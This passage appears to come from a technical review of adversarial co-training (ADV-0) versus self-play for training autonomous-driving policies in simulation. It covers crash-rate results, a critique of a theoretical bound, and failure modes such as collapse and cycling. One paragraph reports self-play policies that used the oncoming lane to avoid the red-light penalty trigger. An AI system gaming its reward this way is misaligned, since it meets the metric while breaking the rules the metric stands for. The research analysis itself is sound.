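In practice, the predictor proposes 32 paths, and ADV-0 picks one with probability proportional to $e^{-J/\tau}$. This rule omits the prior likelihood because the candidates already come from the predictor, so including it would count it twice. That is correct if the candidates are random draws, since common paths then appear more often. But the predictor's settings include a step that normally removes near-duplicates, so a rare path may appear as often as a common one. If each path in the table appeared once, this rule at temperature 5 would choose the sharp cut-in 63% of the time instead of 32%.

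### Preference learning while the policy trains

Choosing among candidates cannot help if the predictor never proposes the dangerous path. Moving the predictor towards $G^*$ directly would require computing $Z$, a sum over every possible path. Preference learning avoids this by comparing two paths in the same scene, where $Z$ is the same for both and cancels out. The loss has the same form as the one *From Attacks to Curricula* uses to favour solvable paths, but ADV-0 favours the path that gives the policy the lower return.

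Training repeats four steps:

1. The current predictor proposes paths for a batch of 32 scenes.
2. ADV-0 estimates the policy's return against each path.
3. It forms pairs whose estimates differ by more than 5 points and whose paths are more than 2 m apart, and trains the predictor to make the more damaging path of each pair likelier.
4. The policy trains against the new traffic for five updates, and the cycle starts again with fresh estimates.

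Simulating every candidate would take too long, so ADV-0, like CAT, compares each one with the last five paths that the policy drove in the scene. For each stored path, it adds up the progress until the first contact and then subtracts the collision penalty. A stored path does not change in response to the candidate, so two candidates can receive different reward estimates only if at least one of them hits a stored path. The estimates therefore leave out any reward the car would lose by stopping or swerving without contact, which weakens the claim that the adversary targets the whole reward.

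The estimates still work fairly well. ADV-0 checked them by simulating 12,800 candidate attacks. The policy's average return was 29.9 under attacks chosen by estimate, 27.6 under the most damaging candidates and 43.2 under random ones. Attacks chosen only for collisions caused more crashes than those chosen by estimate (57% against 51%) but fewer other failures (8% against 21%), and the policy's average return under them was 34.6. The estimate penalises early contact most because the car then loses the most progress, and a car that has to react early may be more likely to leave the road or stall.

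Most of the attack's strength comes from this choice among candidates. Against a policy trained on recorded traffic, ADV-0 with the original predictor caused crashes in 12.5% of scenes when it followed the predictor's likelihoods and in 36.3% when it picked the most damaging path. Preference learning raised the rate to 40.7%. That made ADV-0 the strongest learned or optimised attack in the comparison, ahead of CAT at 36.8%, but a set of hand-written attack rules reached 69.6%.

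### Policies trained with ADV-0 against other attacks

The main experiment trained policies on 400 Waymo scenes and tested them on 100 others. One of the test attacks was SAGE, the generator by Nie and colleagues, which no policy in the comparison had trained against. Each figure below averages results from six reinforcement-learning algorithms, with five training runs each. The first five columns of figures give crash rates.

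| Training | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 attacks | CAT attacks | SAGE attacks | Attack rules | Route completion, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% | 64.4% |
| Attack rules | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% | 65.0% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 67.6% |
| ADV-0 without preference learning | 16.7% | 31.7% | 29.9% | 27.0% | 23.9% | 68.3% |
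| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% | 71.0% |

ADV-0 had the lowest crash rate in every kind of traffic and the highest route completion, so excessive caution does not explain its lead. Averaged over the five kinds of traffic, it crashed 3.9 percentage points less often than CAT. Preference learning accounts for 1.8 of those points. More than half of that gain comes from TD3, whose crash rate fell by 5.9 points, while the other five algorithms improved by about one point on average.

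Training with ADV-0 gave better results than CAT but took longer, at 5.9 hours for a million steps compared with 4.0. The developers also tested the version of each policy that did best in validation. The training and test sets together account for all 500 scenes they selected, so it is unclear which scenes they used for validation.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* argues that other methods do well against their own attacks and worse against unfamiliar ones. In the table, however, CAT's policies crashed less often against SAGE and the rule-based attacks than against CAT itself. Nie and colleagues did find the claimed pattern, as CAT's policy had a crash rate of 29.8% against CAT's attacks and 38.9% against rule-based attacks. Results on a single unfamiliar generator therefore depend partly on how strong that generator is.

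The trained policies crashed in 27.0% of scenes on average when the estimates counted only collisions, 24.0% with the full estimate, and 23.7% with returns from actual simulation. They crashed in 25.8% with the full estimate but no preference learning, so the collision-only adversary gave worse results even though it learned from preferences.

The other comparison, run only with TD3, tested whether the adversary has to keep learning. One version tuned the predictor once, against the untrained policy, with the same amount of computing, and then kept it fixed. Policies trained with this version crashed in 37.8% of scenes, compared with 34.4% for those trained on recorded traffic and 25.5% for those trained with full ADV-0. This is good evidence that an adversary tuned to an early policy can become worse than having no adversary.

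### Motion planners and rare recorded events

ADV-0 also fine-tunes two planners that had learned by imitation. PlanTF scores several possible paths, and SMART builds a path piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. Average crash rates fell from 35.7% to 26.3% for PlanTF and from 39.6% to 30.5% for SMART. In recorded traffic they fell much less, from 22.0% to 19.9% for PlanTF and from 25.5% to 23.0% for SMART.

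These results lack the control that mattered in KING's experiments, because no planner received the same reinforcement learning on recorded traffic. The fine-tuning added both adversarial traffic and reinforcement learning with explicit penalties for collisions, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with the adversary.

To test the policies without generated attacks, the developers searched 500 further Waymo recordings for rare events, such as a time to collision below 0.4 seconds, very hard braking, or unusual combinations of paths. When the surrounding cars reacted to the ego vehicle, ADV-0's policies had near misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 83% for CAT's policies and 90% for policies trained on recorded traffic. The three groups spent 34%, 45% and 70% of the time, respectively, in situations where only braking harder than 6 m/s² could have prevented a crash.

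This is the ADV-0 test most relevant to real traffic, but its results don't include how often the policies crashed. A near miss counts only if no collision follows, so a policy could lower its near-miss rate by crashing. The need for hard braking also fell, so crashing is unlikely to be the main reason for the lower near-miss rate. The four categories are also small, with 16 to 37 scenes each.

### What the theoretical bound guarantees

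The paper derives a lower bound on how well a policy trained with ADV-0 does in real traffic:

$$J_{\text{real}} \;\ge\; J_{\text{adv}} - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\, V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\Vert\, G_{\text{ref}})}.$$

$J_{\text{real}}$ and $J_{\text{adv}}$ are the policy's average returns in real and adversarial traffic, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The divergence is an average over scenes.

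With $\gamma = 0.99$, as in the experiments, the factor in front of the square root is about 140 times $V_{\max}$. No return can be lower than $-V_{\max}$, so the bound is vacuous once the divergence exceeds about 0.0002. ADV-0 reports a "KL drift" of 0.27 after two million training steps. If this is the divergence in the bound, the penalty is about 73 times the largest possible return. The drift may be a different quantity, since ADV-0 also reports a drift of 0.11 for CAT, whose predictor never changes.

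The proof assumes that real traffic behaves as the original predictor forecasts, which is least plausible for the rare events that motivate using an adversary. Under this assumption, the bound also does not favour adversarial training. If the adversary never departs from the predictor, the divergence is zero and the penalty disappears, so training on ordinary predicted traffic gives the tightest guarantee.

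ADV-0 also includes a proof that the adversary and the policy converge to an equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing alone. The proof assumes that each side finds its exact optimum at every round, whereas the real system uses 32 candidates, approximate estimates and neural networks that improve gradually. The paper acknowledges these differences and presents the theory as motivation for the method, so the case for ADV-0 depends on its experiments.

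### How co-training fails

Results got worse when the adversary always chose the most damaging path, and ADV-0 suggests this was because unavoidable crashes overwhelmed the policy. A temperature of 0.1 worked better than values near zero, and better than 5, which made the attacks too weak. But even at 0.1, the adversary is about 150 times as likely to choose a path that lowers the policy's score by an extra half point. Temperatures of 0.1 and near zero differ mainly when several attacks are almost equally damaging, so the benefit may come more from varied attacks than from milder ones.

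The adversary can also collapse onto one attack. If braking hard just after a cut-in nearly always works, training makes that manoeuvre more likely, other attacks disappear from the traffic, and the policy learns to handle only this one. Requiring the paths in each pair to lie a minimum distance apart should help. Lowering that minimum from 2 m to 1 m raised the average crash rate slightly, from 24.0% to 24.6%. ADV-0's predictor became more varied by one measure, as the share of attacks from rare groups of paths rose from 14% to 25% during training.

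A third failure is cycling, in which the policy and the adversary keep undoing what the other has just learned. Suppose a policy can leave extra room on its left or on its right, and crashes in 10% of attacks from the side it guards and 50% from the other. When it guards the left, the adversary learns to attack from the right. The policy then learns to guard the right, and the adversary returns to the left. After each round of policy training, the policy crashes in only 10% of the current adversary's attacks, but the next adversary will raise this to 50%. Choosing which side to guard at random, with equal probability, would hold the rate at 30% against either attack, but training the policy and adversary in turn may not converge to this strategy.

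Keeping earlier attacks in the training data counteracts cycling, because the policy continues to train against them while it learns to handle new ones. In ADV-0, algorithms such as TD3 and SAC do this to some extent because they reuse recent experience, whereas PPO discards its data after each round of updates. None of five long runs collapsed, but cycling could still have occurred, since it can continue while the average return stays steady. Testing the final policy against adversaries saved earlier in training would reveal cycling. Training a new adversary against the frozen policy, as Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden did for their highway follower, would show whether weaknesses had become harder to find.

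### Self-play without a designated enemy

In self-play, the policy learns by driving among copies of itself. *TerraZero* (2026) calls this an automatic curriculum, because the traffic becomes more competent as the policy does. The best-known example for driving is Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented in 2025. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), Gigaflow trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres.

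Copies of one careful driver would make gentle traffic, so Gigaflow gives each car different reward settings and tells the policy which ones apply. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a similar system and describe the method in detail. A car that hits another loses

$$C\,(1 + 0.1\,v)$$

points, where $v$ is its speed in m/s and each car draws its own $C$ between 0 and 1. Reaching the next point on its route earns 0.25. At 10 m/s, a car with $C = 1$ loses 2 points in a crash, while one with $C = 0.1$ loses only 0.2, less than it gains from the next route point. Some cars therefore drive recklessly, although none gains anything from a crash itself. This avoids an adversary that overwhelms the policy, but also means that nothing in the training searches for the policy's particular weaknesses.

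Sisask and colleagues report that Gigaflow drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). The test used self-play traffic, where the other cars also try to avoid most crashes. On routes in CARLA, where the traffic is different, Gigaflow's driving scores were between 92 and 99 out of 100 on three benchmarks.

Their own two policies, which use different network designs, scored only 17 to 30. One of them, a transformer, hit vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow, so most of the gap between their scores comes from other failures, such as ignoring stop signs, running red lights and turning the wrong way. In 16% of the red-light violations they inspected, the car had used the oncoming lane to get around the line that triggers the penalty. Self-play can therefore teach a policy to avoid other cars without teaching it the rules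 of the road, because learning those depends on the reward.

### Self-play policies in unfamiliar traffic

A policy trained only among copies of itself may fail among drivers who behave differently. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* trained policies for 100 billion steps and measured their at-fault collisions among copies and among cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model. More training did not close the gap in collisions between the two. The paper describes Gigaflow's varied rewards as a good remedy.

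*CounterPlay* (2026) found that even a policy trained with varied rewards still failed to yield, or got stuck, after 100 billion steps of self-play. Another billion steps of ordinary training changed its score by less than half a point. CounterPlay goes back to a moment before a failure, looks for a driving style that would have avoided it, and trains the policy on the result. On a set of interactive scenes, the policy trained this way scored 7.9 points higher than one given more ordinary training. The gain was largest in replayed human traffic (10.0 points) and smallest among cautious copies of the policy (5.7). Like ADV-0, CounterPlay concentrates training on the policy's current failures, but it changes the ego vehicle's response instead of making the traffic more hostile.

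In self-play, the copies of the policy may matter less than the amount and variety of driving. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy trained with up to ten copies of itself with one trained as the only learning car in the same simulator. The two did about equally well over six closed-loop tests, although the self-play version had twice as many updates.

*SHRED* (2026) trains vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists together with separate rewards and equations of motion, whereas Gigaflow moves all of them like cars. Self-play drivers may develop habits that people cannot predict, so *SPACeR* (2025) rewards them for staying close to a learned model of human traffic. This reward is similar to ADV-0's penalty for leaving the traffic prior, but it applies to every driver. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to policies that drive from images, which the ADV-0 paper leaves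 for future work.

### What a direct comparison would need

No study seems to have directly compared adversarial co-training with self-play. ADV-0's experiments do not include a self-play policy, and the two approaches differ greatly in scale and in how they have been tested.

| System | Training experience | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 1 million steps (28 hours of driving) | Nine-second Waymo scenes, with and without attacks |
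| Gigaflow | 1.6 billion km | CARLA routes, recorded scenes and long drives among copies |
| Sisask and colleagues | 57 or 630 years of driving, depending on the model | CARLA routes, recorded scenes and their own scenarios |
| CounterPlay | 100 billion steps, then 1 billion more | Two sets of scenes, each with eight kinds of traffic |

At an average of 36 km/h, ADV-0's 28 hours of driving would cover about 1,000 km, less than a millionth of Gigaflow's distance. ADV-0's policies still crash in 15.9% of ordinary recorded scenes. The adversary may therefore help only because the policies have had too little training, and the benefit could shrink or disappear after billions of kilometres. But a self-play policy that rarely crashes when driving among copies of itself could still be easy to defeat with an attack designed for it.

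The quickest test would be to run ADV-0's attack against a finished self-play policy and check that the crashes were avoidable. A fuller study would train one copy of that policy further with self-play and another with ADV-0, for the same number of steps. Testing both on recorded rare events and against newly trained adversaries would show whether training against a designated adversary still helps at that scale. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) comes closest to combining the approaches, since it uses the policy's uncertainty to steer self-play towards situations that are difficult for the policy.
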